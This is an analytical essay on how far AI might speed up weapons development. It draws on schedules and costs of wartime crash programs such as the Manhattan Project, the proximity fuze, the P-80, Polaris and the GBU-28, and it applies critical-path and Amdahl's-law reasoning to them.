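# What AI Could and Could Not Speed Up in Weapons Development: Evidence from Wartime Crash Programs

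## Crash programs and the steps from idea to weapon in use

In a crash program, a government gives a weapons project overriding priority for money, people and materials so that the weapon is ready as soon as possible. The best-known example is the Manhattan Project, which produced the American atomic bomb during the Second World War. At its peak in June 1944 it employed a little over 125,000 people, almost one in every thousand Americans, and the bomb cost $1.83 billion in the money of the time (Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). That was about nine days of American war spending. Other crash programs have been far smaller. In February 1991 the US Air Force took about two weeks to get the GBU-28, a bomb for attacking deep bunkers, from official approval to its first target.

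Peacetime weapons programs wait for budget votes, reviews, and engineers whom other projects also want. A crash program removes most of these waits, so we can see from the remaining time which steps are slow in themselves. Past crash programs are therefore useful evidence on how much sooner a new weapon would be in use if artificial intelligence (AI) took over much of the research and design. Some people expect new weapon generations every few months. Here, a weapon generation means a new type that makes its predecessor clearly inferior and is in use in large enough numbers to matter, not just a new design or prototype.

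The evidence is biased because people mostly remember the crash programs that worked. Ord points out that all five major powers of the Second World War tried to develop an atomic bomb, but only the United States had one before the war ended.

### The six stages

Six stages lie between an idea and a weapon in use: concept, design, materials, tooling and production, testing, and training.

The concept stage starts from a military need and the available science, and ends with a principle that ought to meet the need and some reason to believe it will. Either the need or the science can come first. The need came first for the proximity fuze, which sets off a shell when it comes near its target. Kolakowski's *Naval Proving Ground at Dahlgren and the Hidden History* quotes the US Navy's requirement for a fuze that would detonate automatically within destructive range. For the atomic bomb, the science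 came first, with the German chemist Otto Hahn's discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938. Engineers sometimes build a proof of concept at this stage, an item that shows a method works but is not intended for production or service.

Design turns the principle into drawings, specifications and software that a factory can work from. Each design iteration is a round of designing, building or simulating, testing and correcting. The length of the stage is the number of iterations times their average length.

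The next stage is obtaining materials (metals, fuels, explosives and bought-in components) with known properties and in sufficient amounts. Lead time is the wait between ordering something and being able to use it. Materials also need qualification, the tests and records that show a material, part or weapon is fit for service. This stage took most of the money in the atomic bomb program. By Ord's breakdown, 80 percent went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that made the nuclear material, and 4 percent went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that developed the bomb. He warns that spending understates how hard the scientific part was, because no budget could have added many more first-rate scientists.

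Tooling is the machines, dies, jigs and fixtures that a manufacturer makes or sets up to produce one item. A factory that has tooling, materials and a design can deliver weapons in quantity. Production of the proximity fuze involved 112 companies, and its unit cost fell from $732 in 1942 to $18 in 1945, according to Kolakowski. Additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, builds parts layer by layer from powder or filament. It needs little special tooling, so proposals for faster weapons development often include it.

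Tests of prototypes and production samples lead either to release for service or to a list of faults and a return to design. Testing continues long after production begins. American industry made 22 million proximity fuzes by the end of the war, and 1.8 million of them went to testing. Aircraft flew daily samples up to 3,000 miles to the Navy's proving ground at Dahlgren, Virginia.

Training produces crews who can operate the weapon, mechanics who can keep it working and officers who know how to use it. The fuze's developers traveled to the fronts to teach its users, according to Defense Media Network. There was much less time to train with the GBU-28. According to Kopp (2005), in *Raytheon / Texas Instruments GBU-28 Bunker Buster*, the wing assigned to drop it had 60 hours' notice, and the crews learned of the mission only while the bombs were crossing the Atlantic. The wing scrapped its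 first flight plans after an airman from the test squadron explained the bomb's peculiarities.

These stages overlap. Starting a later one before an earlier one is finished is called concurrency, and crash programs rely heavily on it. It saves time but risks building the wrong factory. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office, President Roosevelt authorized the full-scale plants for the atomic bomb on 28 December 1942. The first bomb test came two and a half years later.

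The critical path, the longest chain of tasks in which each has to wait for the one before, sets the earliest possible finish date. The binding constraint is the stage or input that holds up the whole program, however fast the others go. The prototype of the P-80, the first jet fighter that the US Army Air Forces put into operation, is a small, clear example. According to Ortensie's *75th Anniversary of the P-80*, the airframe was complete except for its engine when inspectors saw it at Lockheed's Burbank plant in July 1943. The engine had to come from England and arrived on 2 November. An accident on 17 November set the schedule back, a replacement engine came on 29 December, and the aircraft flew on 8 January 1944. Faster drafting at Lockheed would not have saved time in those last months.

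### Four finish lines

How long a weapon took depends on the endpoint chosen. People use four different endpoints and often do not say which one they mean. The first is a finished design, with drawings complete enough to build from. The second is a first working prototype, a single item that performs as designed. The third is first use, when forces in the field use the weapon for its purpose. The fourth is useful numbers in service, when enough units have the weapon, and can operate and maintain it, to make a difference in a war.

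The P-80 shows how long it can take to get from a prototype to a weapon in use. Lockheed designed and built the prototype in 143 days, a figure that Waid, in *History in Two*, and most other accounts repeat. That count ends before the first engine run, so it is not the time it took to get a jet fighter. The first flight came about seven months after the go-ahead. Two pre-production aircraft flew a few reconnaissance missions in Italy in early 1945, but the type saw no combat in that war. It was available in large numbers by June 1950, when the Korean War began. The gap before 1950 is weak evidence of how fast Lockheed could have built the aircraft, since for most of that time there was no war to hurry for.

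The time between steps differed for other weapons. The Americans tested the first atomic device on 16 July 1945, according to the National Park Service timeline, and used the bomb weeks later, in August. The submarine George Washington made the first underwater launch of a Polaris missile on 20 July 1960, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS George Washington (SSBN-598)*, and left on patrol that November. The full fleet of 41 missile submarines was not complete until 1967.

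For the GBU-28, the last gap, from first use to a tested weapon in stock, is the widest relative to the rest. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL Munitions History* puts development and deployment at a record 28 days. At that point the Air Force had two bombs, one of which missed its target. By Kopp's account, it completed the testing and built up a stock in the months after the war.

### Crash pace and peacetime pace

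From go-ahead to first use, five American crash programs took between 13 days and five years.

| Weapon | Go-ahead | First use | Time between | Dates from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | September 1942 | August 1945 | 35 months | Ord |
| Proximity fuze | 17 August 1940 | 5 January 1943 | nearly 29 months | Kolakowski |
| P-80 jet fighter | June 1943 | early 1945 (reconnaissance only) | about 20 months | Ortensie, Waid |
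| Polaris missile | November 1955 | November 1960 (first patrol) | 60 months | Jones |
| GBU-28 bomb | 14 February 1991 | 27 February 1991 | 13 days | Kopp |

Each starting date involves a choice. For the atomic bomb, September 1942 is when the Army put General Leslie Groves in charge and the project received the top priority rating, AA-1. Roosevelt had already given a tentative go-ahead after a meeting on 9 October 1941, described in the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. Counting from that date gives 46 months, and counting from the approval of the plants gives 31. The P-80 has two contract dates. According to Ortensie, a letter contract followed six days after Lockheed's proposal of June 1943, while Kirtland Air Force Base dates the contract to 16 October. The June date fits the work better, since inspectors were already examining the aircraft in July.

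Sources disagree about the original deadline for Polaris, so it is unclear when the rush began. *SSP Celebrates the Command's 70th Birthday* (Jones, 2025), a Navy article, says that Rear Admiral William Raborn had five years to deliver from the program's start in November 1955, and that the first patrol left two days before that deadline. The Naval Submarine League says the original date was 1963, and that the Navy moved it up to December 1960 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. If the League is right, Polaris may have run at full crash pace for only about three of its five years.

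The GBU-28's 13-day figure understates its development time the most. The Air Force had been comparing options for such a weapon since October 1990, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Guided Bomb Unit-28 (GBU-28)* dates the start of fabrication to 1 February, two weeks before the official go-ahead. The bomb also used largely existing parts, so it needed very little materials or tooling work.

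The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, is the best current source for the peacetime comparison. It covers 75 major programs and measures cycle time, the months from program start to initial operational capability, which usually means that some units have received the system and can operate and maintain it. The 43 programs that had reached that point took an average of 132 months, or 11 years. Another 17 had not reached it and were expected to take 149 months. The other 15 have no reported date or a classified one. GAO's headline figure of just over 12 years is therefore closer to the forecast for the 17 programs than to the average for the 43. GAO expects the figure to rise because several programs have yet to set new dates after long delays.

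The eleven years for GAO's programs and the three for the atomic bomb measure different things. Initial operational capability requires something close to useful numbers of a weapon, a standard that two bombs in Saudi Arabia or two jets in Italy would not have met. GAO's programs also include aircraft carriers, submarines and satellites, and a program generally enters the list only if its development costs more than $1 billion or its procurement more than $4.5 billion. These differences widen the gap, while averages of completed programs narrow it by leaving out failures such as the M-10 Booker vehicle, which the Army ended, unfinished, after more than seven years of development.

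Even so, part of the difference is real, and much of it comes from delays that crash programs did not have. Ord calculates that the United States spent more than a hundred times as much on the atomic bomb in the three years after September 1942 as in the three years before, when a badly run and poorly funded committee was responsible for the project. According to a history reproduced on the blog Team Submarine, Raborn's office had an "unprecedented exemption from the usual Navy bureaucracy". A veteran of that office interviewed for *The Evolution of Strategic Systems Programs Across 70 years* (Hernandez, 2026) remembers Polaris as very well supported and funded, whereas its successor, Poseidon, had to compete with the Vietnam War and the space program. The GBU-28 team left the paperwork until after the bomb had been dropped.

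AI could speed up a peacetime program without speeding up a crash program. In an invented example, a peacetime program lasts 11 years, four of them spent waiting for approvals, contracts and money. Software that drafts the documents and speeds up the reviews removes three of those four years, so the program takes eight years, or 27 percent less time. A crash program for the same weapon would have skipped the waiting and taken seven years, with or without the software. To beat that pace, AI would have to shorten the designing, making, testing or teaching.

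Paperwork may not explain most of the 11 years, either. The Pentagon has a lighter procedure, the middle tier of acquisition, for prototyping or fielding a system within five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies, and that many of those struggled to deliver anything usable in time. The F-15EX fighter entered with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years. This evidence suggests that lighter rules help mainly when the technology is ready. Even crash programs have an administrative delay before someone decides to begin, which for the atomic bomb lasted more than three years after the news of fission.

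The AI systems of late 2026, chiefly large language models that can operate software tools, do engineering and research work on a computer. They write and test code, search the literature, run simulations, analyze data and draft designs, while people set the goals and check much of the work. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, US Navy engineer Sean Lavelle suggests that with far more capable systems, military innovation could take weeks instead of decades. He spends most of the essay on how laboratories, test ranges, production lines and data from the field would prevent this. His "decades" is a peacetime baseline, and it is long even compared with GAO's average. His argument is an opinion unsupported by measurements, and his list of steps doesn't treat materials or training separately. The essay leaves open the important question of what happens to each of the six stages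 when thinking takes little time or effort, and whether first use and useful numbers would then come any sooner, or only the finished design.

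## How much a whole program gains when one stage speeds up

If AI made the design of a weapon ten times faster, the whole program would speed up by much less, because the other stages would take as long as before. The size of the gain depends on whether the stages follow one another, overlap or repeat. Simple arithmetic covers all three cases, and historians know the schedule of the atomic bomb well enough to apply it to a real program.

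### Stages in sequence

Suppose first that the stages follow one another without overlap. Let p be the share of the total time that one stage takes, and s the factor by which that stage speeds up. The other stages still take their share, 1 − p, while the faster stage now takes p/s. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the speedup of the whole program:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who argued in the 1960s that extra processors speed up only the part of a calculation they can share.

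In a program of 50 months with 20 months of design, p is 0.4. If AI makes design ten times faster, design takes 2 months and the whole program takes 32, so the program runs 1.56 times faster. Making design a hundred times faster brings the total to 30.2 months. Even if design took no time, the other 30 months would remain, so the program could never run more than 1.67 times faster. Once design is ten times faster, further gains in design speed can save at most two months. Doubling the speed of a testing stage that takes 15 of the other 30 months would save 7.5 months.

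By the same formula, fast design should help a crash program proportionally more than a peacetime one. The invented weapon from earlier needs 11 years in peacetime and seven as a crash program. If design takes two years in both cases, instant design would make the peacetime program 1.22 times faster and the crash program 1.4 times faster. But this assumes that the crash program runs its stages in sequence, and crash programs mostly overlap them.

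### Stages in parallel

When stages overlap, the finish date depends on the critical path. To find it, a planner lists the tasks and what each one has to wait for. A task's earliest finish is its duration plus the latest finish among the tasks it waits for. The critical path is the chain of tasks leading to the last finish. Every other task has slack, meaning it can slip by some amount without delaying the end.

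Suppose a weapon needs 12 months of design, 24 months to build a plant for its material, and 4 months of production, which can't start until both the design and the plant are ready. If the builders wait for the design before starting the plant, the program takes 40 months. If they start the plant on the first day, it takes 28, and design has 12 months of slack. If AI did the design in a day, the sequential program would fall from 40 months to 28, but the concurrent program would still take 28.

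In this example, concurrency and instant design each remove the same 12 months, so a program that already has one gains no time from the other. Fast design would still protect a concurrent program against building the wrong plant. Suppose the design is finished in month 12 and calls for changes that add 10 months to the plant's construction. The program then takes 38 months, only two fewer than if the builders had waited for the design. A correct design on the first day would avoid those changes.

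Gains also stop as soon as another path becomes the longest. If design in the concurrent program takes 30 months instead of 12, design is on the critical path and the program takes 34 months. Speeding up design can then save at most six months, because after that the plant becomes the longest path.

### Repeated cycles

Weapons rarely work on the first attempt, so teams go through design, building and testing several times. A weapon that needs eight cycles, each with 6 weeks of design and 10 weeks of building and testing, would take 128 weeks.

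| Number of cycles | Design time per cycle | Building and testing per cycle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 weeks | 10 weeks | 128 weeks |
| 8 | 1 day | 10 weeks | about 81 weeks |
| 5 | 6 weeks | 10 weeks | 80 weeks |
| 4 | 6 weeks | 10 weeks | 64 weeks |
| 4 | 1 day | 10 weeks | about 41 weeks |

Needing fewer cycles can save more time than speeding up design. Cutting design to one day saves 47 weeks, while dropping three of the eight cycles without speeding up design saves 48. Halving the number of cycles saves far more than one-day design, and doing both brings the total to about 41 weeks, roughly a third of the original.

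Very fast design might lengthen a program. Designers who can produce a new version in a day may send less careful versions to the test range. If the program then needed 13 cycles instead of eight, it would take 132 weeks instead of 128, even with one-day design. A team could instead keep the six weeks of design and use AI to examine many more versions before building one. If that cut the number of cycles to three, the program would take 48 weeks. How many cycles this saves depends on how well calculation can replace building and testing, which varies a great deal between weapons.

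### The Manhattan Project's schedule

The Manhattan Project worked on making nuclear material and designing the bomb at the same time almost from the start. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Groves decided on 19 October 1942 to set up a separate laboratory to design the bomb, and on 25 November he chose Los Alamos, New Mexico, as its site. The same month, the committee that set the project's policy decided to skip pilot plants for three of the methods of making nuclear material and go straight from research to industrial scale. It chose to build plutonium factories before anyone had run a reactor, since physicists in Chicago did not achieve the first nuclear chain reaction until 2 December. Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants later that month.

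Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, released in August 1945, dates definite plans for a plutonium production plant to the start of 1943. Construction at Hanford, in Washington State, began in mid-1943, according to OSTI. The first of its three reactors was complete by the middle of August 1944 and started up on 27 September, and operators discharged the first irradiated uranium on 25 December, as OSTI records elsewhere. The other two reactors were complete by February 1945. OSTI lists reactor D as the last to be finished, but a caption in the official history *The New World*, in the copy hosted by the Department of Energy (2013), has D running with a full load on 17 December 1944. Los Alamos received its first Hanford plutonium in early February 1945, about twenty months after construction began.

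Meanwhile, the scientists had gathered at Los Alamos in early 1943 under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. In *Manhattan*, the Army historian Vincent Jones (1985) describes two bomb designs. The gun-type design used well-established techniques, and some staff thought it would almost certainly work. The implosion design was new and far harder. By the summer of 1944 the laboratory had models of both, but it still didn't know how much nuclear material an effective bomb would need. Jones says the success of the entire project depended on the answer. By then, builders had been working on Hanford for about a year.

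The project could do this because it didn't need the bomb's drawings to build the plants. A reactor makes plutonium the same way whatever bomb the plutonium goes into. The bomb's design did affect how much material the plants had to make and how pure it had to be, and the project dealt with that uncertainty by building as much capacity as it could. Other weapons may not allow this. For example, the tools for stamping out airframe parts depend on the shape of the airframe.

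If the plants had waited for a finished bomb design, the first bomb would have come in late 1947, long after the war was over. Los Alamos tested a device a little over two years after its first staff arrived, and the plants delivered enough plutonium for one bomb about 29 months after Roosevelt's approval. In that sequence, instant design would have saved more than two years. This calculation is only an illustration, because Los Alamos could not have finished its design without samples from the plants.

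Forecasts made during the project were more accurate for the familiar gun-type design than for the new implosion design. In February 1944 the policy committee told Roosevelt there was "a chance, and a fair one" of a first bomb in the late fall of that year, if a design using a minimum of material proved feasible. This was far too hopeful on material alone, because Hanford had no working reactor until late September. In August 1944 Groves sent General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, a new timetable. He expected between five and eleven implosion bombs from March through June 1945. If the project had to rely on the gun-type design instead, the first bomb would be ready on 1 August 1945. The gun-type bomb was dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August. The implosion forecast was far off. By the end of June nobody had tested an implosion device, and Los Alamos had enough plutonium for only two.

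In late February 1945 the gun group at Los Alamos froze its design, which meant a usable weapon would be ready by July. The laboratory's leaders also chose which implosion model to manufacture. Data from Hanford indicated that plutonium would begin to arrive in quantity in May. Robert S. Norris, a biographer of Groves, says in an account for the Nuclear Museum that Groves could not see until around then roughly when he would have enough plutonium for a test device and a combat bomb.

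### Where the money went

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives cumulative costs by site through the end of 1945, in dollars of the time. The shares below are calculated from those figures.

| Site or project | Cost (million dollars) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mainly uranium plants) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium plant) | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5% |
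| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

Two plants at Oak Ridge, which used different methods to produce bomb-grade uranium, each cost about a quarter of the total. The Brookings total is a little higher than Ord's $1.83 billion because it includes the last four months of 1945. The gap would be wider if Brookings, like Ord, also counted the $76 million that the Air Force spent modifying bombers and training their crews.

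Ord and Brookings both take their figures from *The New World*, by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson (1962), so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The website The President and the Bomb calls the book a "first draft" of the history. Hewlett wrote it with access to classified files, and officials of the Atomic Energy Commission could modify it. Brookings adds that nobody appears to know what each facility cost each year, so the accounts can't show which site was delaying the others at a given time.

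Ord finds that about two thirds of the Manhattan Project's money went into construction and one third into operation, and that labor was divided the same way. He estimates total labor at around 220,000 person-years. People kept leaving because of bad working conditions, so about 500,000 worked on the project at some point. Just over half the spending came in 1944. The uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs.

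Los Alamos and the other research together took less than 8 percent of the money. If AI had done all of that work for free, the program would have cost about 1.08 times less. The program might have finished more than 1.08 times sooner, though, because the formula for time saved needs each stage's share of time along the critical path, not its share of cost. Los Alamos cost little, but its work took more than two years, and for part of 1945 it may have been holding up a finished bomb. The delivery dates of the nuclear material are a better measure of that delay.

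### If bomb design had taken no time

In *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2025) worked out from declassified graphs how much nuclear material had reached Los Alamos by each date. Dividing that by the amount each bomb used shows when there was enough for one.

| Bomb | Enough material at Los Alamos | Exploded | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plutonium device | about 30 May 1945 | 16 July 1945 (test) | about 7 weeks |
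| Second plutonium device | about 27 June 1945 | 9 August 1945 (Nagasaki) | about 6 weeks |
| Uranium bomb | about 17 July 1945 | 6 August 1945 (Hiroshima) | about 3 weeks |

Designing the uranium bomb instantly would have saved practically no time. Los Alamos froze the design in February but did not have enough uranium until about five months later. By 20 May it had received only 70 percent of what the bomb used. The final three weeks went to turning the last of the uranium into finished parts, then shipping and assembling the bomb on Tinian, the Pacific island from which the bombers flew.

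If a finished and trusted design had been waiting, the plutonium bomb could have been used several weeks earlier. The earliest possible date was about 30 May, plus the time to purify, shape and ship the metal. If those steps took about as long as they did for the uranium bomb, the first use could have come around 20 June, some seven weeks before Hiroshima. If the project had still insisted on a test, the first load of plutonium would have gone to the test and the second, complete on 27 June, to the war. First use would then have come in mid-July, about three weeks early. Even with no time allowed for purifying, shaping and shipping, the gain could not have exceeded ten weeks.

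Saving three to ten weeks in a 35-month program is a speedup of between 1.02 and 1.07. Los Alamos had worked on the bomb for about 27 of those 35 months, or 77 percent. With that share and instant design, the formula for stages in sequence gives a speedup of about 4.3. The formula overstates the speedup because most of the work at Los Alamos ran in parallel with building and running the plants, and only the last few weeks lay on the critical path.

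These dates are uncertain by about a week. Wellerstein read the plutonium figures off a printed graph with weekly points, and his total for 29 August almost exactly matches a Los Alamos inventory. His figures for Hanford's production are rougher, with an error he puts at around a fifth of a bomb's worth, or about a week's output in June 1945. The Hanford figures run about ten days ahead of the Los Alamos ones, which he attributes to packing and shipping, since Hanford sent its plutonium by truck once a week. If a bomb had been waiting for plutonium, Hanford might have shipped it faster, but that could have saved at most those ten days.

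It is harder to say how much of the seven weeks before the test was due to design. According to Jones, the test team was still reporting trouble in early July with the implosion device, but also with the wiring at the test site and the arrival of the plutonium. By Wellerstein's dates, enough plutonium for two devices had already reached Los Alamos, so the worry was probably about purifying and shaping it in time. If so, part of the seven weeks would have remained even with a perfect design, and the gain would have been closer to three weeks than ten.

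The dates are also based on the amount of material each bomb actually used. A better design might have needed less, so faster design work could also have shortened the materials stage. Jones reports that the mathematician John von Neumann's calculations in 1943 suggested that implosion could save material, and that project leaders hoped it would save months. Half of the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb had reached Los Alamos by 25 March 1945. If a perfect design had needed only that half, its material would have been ready more than four months before Hiroshima, and the program would have run about 1.15 times faster. Nobody had such a design in 1945. In December 1944 Groves and his scientific adviser James Conant had decided to keep the uranium for the gun-type bomb because early implosion tests had gone poorly.

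Engineers had to design the plants as well as the bomb. About nine months passed between Groves's appointment in September 1942 and the start of construction at Hanford. If all nine months had been design work and AI had eliminated them, along with the ten weeks saved on bomb design, the program would have taken about 24 months instead of 35, a speedup of about 1.5. This is a generous upper limit, because the nine months also included the first chain reaction, an experiment that needed a large supply of purified graphite and uranium. The remaining two years went almost entirely to building and running the plants. Faster drawings might have sped up some of the construction, but the records don't show how often crews had to wait for drawings.

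Designing the bomb instantly might have brought the first one forward by some weeks. Unless the design also needed less material, it would not have changed the number of bombs available at the end of 1945, because that depended on the supply of uranium and plutonium. Wellerstein estimates that the project would not have had enough uranium for a second Hiroshima-type bomb until mid-September 1945. By the end of the year, Hanford had produced enough plutonium for about 16 bombs, including the two devices already used.

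### The plutonium discovery of 1944

The plutonium bomb was not ready when its material was because Los Alamos had to abandon its first design. The laboratory had planned to use the gun-type design with both plutonium and uranium. It worked on the plutonium version first because plutonium set the stricter requirements, so a design that met them would certainly work with uranium. The team began testing guns at a proving ground in September 1943 and received the first two prototypes built for plutonium in March 1944. Until early 1944, the chemists and metallurgists had only microscopic amounts of the metal.

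Larger samples came from an experimental reactor at Oak Ridge, which started on 4 November 1943, according to the National Park Service's *Producing Plutonium*. When its plutonium reached Los Alamos in the spring of 1944, the laboratory's radioactivity group found that it contained an unwanted form of the element that would make a gun-type bomb go off too early. The tests also indicated that Hanford's plutonium would contain far more of this form.

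Oppenheimer told Conant about the problem in early July. On 17 July the project's leaders met in Chicago and stopped work on the plutonium gun at once. They could have built another plant to remove the unwanted form, but that would have delayed a plutonium bomb by many months. They chose instead to use the plutonium in an implosion bomb, though no one had yet shown that implosion would work.

Los Alamos reorganized in August 1944 and then put most of its effort into implosion and the uranium gun, which the discovery did not affect. Work on implosion, which Jones calls a "dark horse", had begun in April 1943 under the physicist Seth Neddermeyer, with few experienced staff and little enthusiasm from his colleagues. Von Neumann's calculations changed the leaders' minds that summer, and they expanded the work in the fall, so the laboratory already had a second design under way when the first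 failed. Even so, implosion took another year, from the July 1944 meeting to the July 1945 test, and the results were discouraging until the early weeks of 1945.

If the gun-type design had worked with plutonium, the plutonium bomb would probably have been complete except for its metal in May 1945, just as the uranium bomb was complete except for its uranium. The discovery that it would not work made design the limiting stage for those last few weeks.

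A faster designer might have caught part of the problem on paper. Jones says that project scientists had known for some time that a reactor would probably make some of the unwanted form, but they did not know how much until they measured plutonium from a working reactor. An AI system in 1943 might have pressed the warning harder and argued for starting serious work on implosion six months sooner. It could not have settled the question without measurements of the material, which did not yet exist in useful amounts.

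The experimental reactor belonged to an Oak Ridge laboratory that cost $27 million, or 1.4 percent of the project's total, by Brookings' figures. The policy committee had voted in November 1942 to skip the pilot stage for plutonium, but the project built the reactor anyway. Without it, Los Alamos would have had to wait for Hanford's first delivery in February 1945 to make the same measurement. If the change to implosion had then taken a year, as it did, the first plutonium bomb would have been ready in early 1946. A small, early supply of reactor-made plutonium may therefore have saved more time on the plutonium bomb than instant design could have.

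Ord suspects that finding the problem much earlier could have hurt the program. Implosion was so hard that the Americans might have abandoned plutonium if they had known from the start that they would need it. By July 1944 Hanford was nearly ready to run, and giving up on plutonium would have wasted most of the investment in it.

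## Conceptual breakthroughs and missing knowledge

The usual figure of 35 months for developing the atomic bomb starts from September 1942, nearly four years after the discovery of fission. For much of those four years, nobody in the American program understood that a practical bomb was possible. AI that reads everything and calculates quickly ought to help most with this kind of delay. How much time it would save depends on how long the idea was actually missing and how long governments and engineers took to act on it.

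### From memorandum to decision

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham in England, wrote a short secret paper for the British government. Most physicists had assumed that a bomb would need an impractical amount of uranium. Frisch and Peierls calculated that a small amount would be enough if it were pure uranium-235, the form that makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, they compared the explosion to that of 1,000 tons of dynamite. The American Nuclear Society calls that figure very conservative in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, and the Hiroshima bomb was about fifteen times as powerful.

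The paper reached Henry Tizard, the Air Ministry's chief scientific adviser, on 19 March 1940, according to Xconomy's *Milestones of Innovation 4* (2015). A committee code-named MAUD took up the question. It first met on 10 April 1940 and approved its reports on 15 July 1941, according to JF Ptak Science Books (2008), a bookseller's blog. Atomic Archive's *The British Mission* dates the reports to the end of July. Prime Minister Winston Churchill decided to go ahead before the official recommendations reached him, because scientists had lobbied him unofficially.

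The United States moved more slowly, although American scientists had been in contact with the committee since the fall of 1940, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee, filed the MAUD report away without showing it to his scientists. Ord describes how the physicist Mark Oliphant flew from Britain to find out why nobody had replied, then persuaded his colleague Ernest Lawrence to press the case in Washington. According to OSTI's *The MAUD Report*, Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, had received a draft through his London office in July 1941, days after a disappointing report from his own advisers. Roosevelt gave his tentative approval on 9 October.

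The memorandum setting out the idea came 15 months after the discovery of fission. The American decision followed almost 19 months later, and the bomb took another 46 months, for a total of about 80 months. If an AI system had worked out the idea the day after the discovery, it would have saved 15 months, a speedup of 1.23. Immediate approval as well would have saved 34 months in all, a speedup of 1.74.

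The larger figure is too high. Frisch and Peierls had to guess some of the properties of uranium-235, and the MAUD scientists spent part of their 15 months measuring them and studying how to separate the isotope. The United States was also at peace in early 1939 and had little reason to spend billions based on a physicist's calculation. Briggs might have filed away even a better-argued report without acting on it.

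Physicists could move very quickly once they had the right clue. After fission became public, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. Before that, physicists had been splitting uranium for four years without realizing it. The chemist Ida Noddack had suggested the correct explanation in 1934, but she offered no proof and few people paid attention. An AI system might have taken her suggestion seriously and proposed the experiment that would settle it. This is probably the most time AI could have saved at any point in the bomb's history, though a discovery in 1934 would have come before governments were preparing for war.

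The MAUD committee's own forecast was too optimistic. It expected a bomb to be ready in about two years, and it took four.

### The cavity magnetron

Weeks before the memorandum, John Randall and Harry Boot, in the same Birmingham physics department, turned another idea into a working device, the cavity magnetron. Radar sends out radio pulses and detects their echoes. With shorter waves, a small antenna can produce a narrow beam and pick out a small target, such as a submarine on the surface. Engineers knew this in the 1930s but had no device that could generate short waves with enough power. The magnetron could, and its first run is usually dated to 21 February 1940.

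British aircraft already carried radar sets that used longer waves before the magnetron. The magnetron made airborne radar far sharper and allowed much smaller antennas. Voices of the Manhattan Project, an oral history archive, overstates the case when it credits the magnetron with making airborne radar possible.

A decision followed this idea without delay because the Admiralty was already paying the Birmingham laboratory to look for such a device. The corvette HMS Orchis took a magnetron radar to sea in the spring of 1941. Night fighters had magnetron sets by the spring of 1942, and bombers used them to find targets from January 1943.

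| | Idea | Decision | First use | Idea to decision | Decision to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | March 1940 | October 1941 | August 1945 | almost 19 months | 46 months |
| Magnetron radar at sea | February 1940 | before the idea | spring 1941 | none | about 13 months, counted from the idea |
| Magnetron radar in bombers | February 1940 | before the idea | January 1943 | none | about 35 months, counted from the idea |

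Britain could use the magnetron quickly because it already had a radar industry, with factories, receivers, displays and trained operators, and the new tube replaced one component. For the atomic bomb, almost everything after the idea depended on plants that had not yet been built. An AI-generated idea would therefore reach the field fastest if it fitted into equipment that a country already makes.

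The magnetron was also less novel than it looks. Hans Hollmann had patented a multi-cavity magnetron in Germany in the 1930s, and Soviet engineers had built similar devices. German engineers preferred other tubes with steadier frequencies. A thorough search of patents and foreign journals in 1938 might have led the British to their design a year or more earlier, but they would still have had to build the device and measure its power.

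### Plutonium as a way round uranium separation

An idea can also remove a material bottleneck. Uranium-235 is chemically identical to the ordinary uranium around it, so separating the two is extremely laborious. That is why the Oak Ridge plants cost so much more than Hanford. Plutonium forms from ordinary uranium in a reactor, but it is a different element, so chemists can separate it much more easily. The plutonium route is the best historical argument for expecting a great deal from AI, because it removed the need for isotope separation, whereas better separation plants would only have made the uranium route somewhat cheaper.

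American physicists concluded from theory in May 1940 that plutonium should work in a bomb, before anyone had isolated any. German physicists reached the same conclusion in July 1940 and British physicists in early 1941. According to Atomic Archive, the British then dropped the idea, partly because they doubted it would work and partly because producing plutonium seemed to need large resources. They didn't know about the plutonium work at Berkeley.

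The idea affected the number of bombs much more than the date of the first one. The uranium bomb fell three days before the plutonium bomb, so the uranium route alone would have given the same date of first use. Without plutonium, the next bomb would not have been ready until September 1945 by Wellerstein's estimate, or until January 1946 by the historian Michael Dennis's estimate in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013).

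Having the idea earlier might not have helped either. The Americans had it in May 1940, but Roosevelt did not approve the full-scale plants until December 1942, 31 months later. Before then, the project needed a sample of the element, a chain reaction and a government willing to pay. AI might have sped up some of the chemistry, but it could not have replaced the reactor, which became the new bottleneck.

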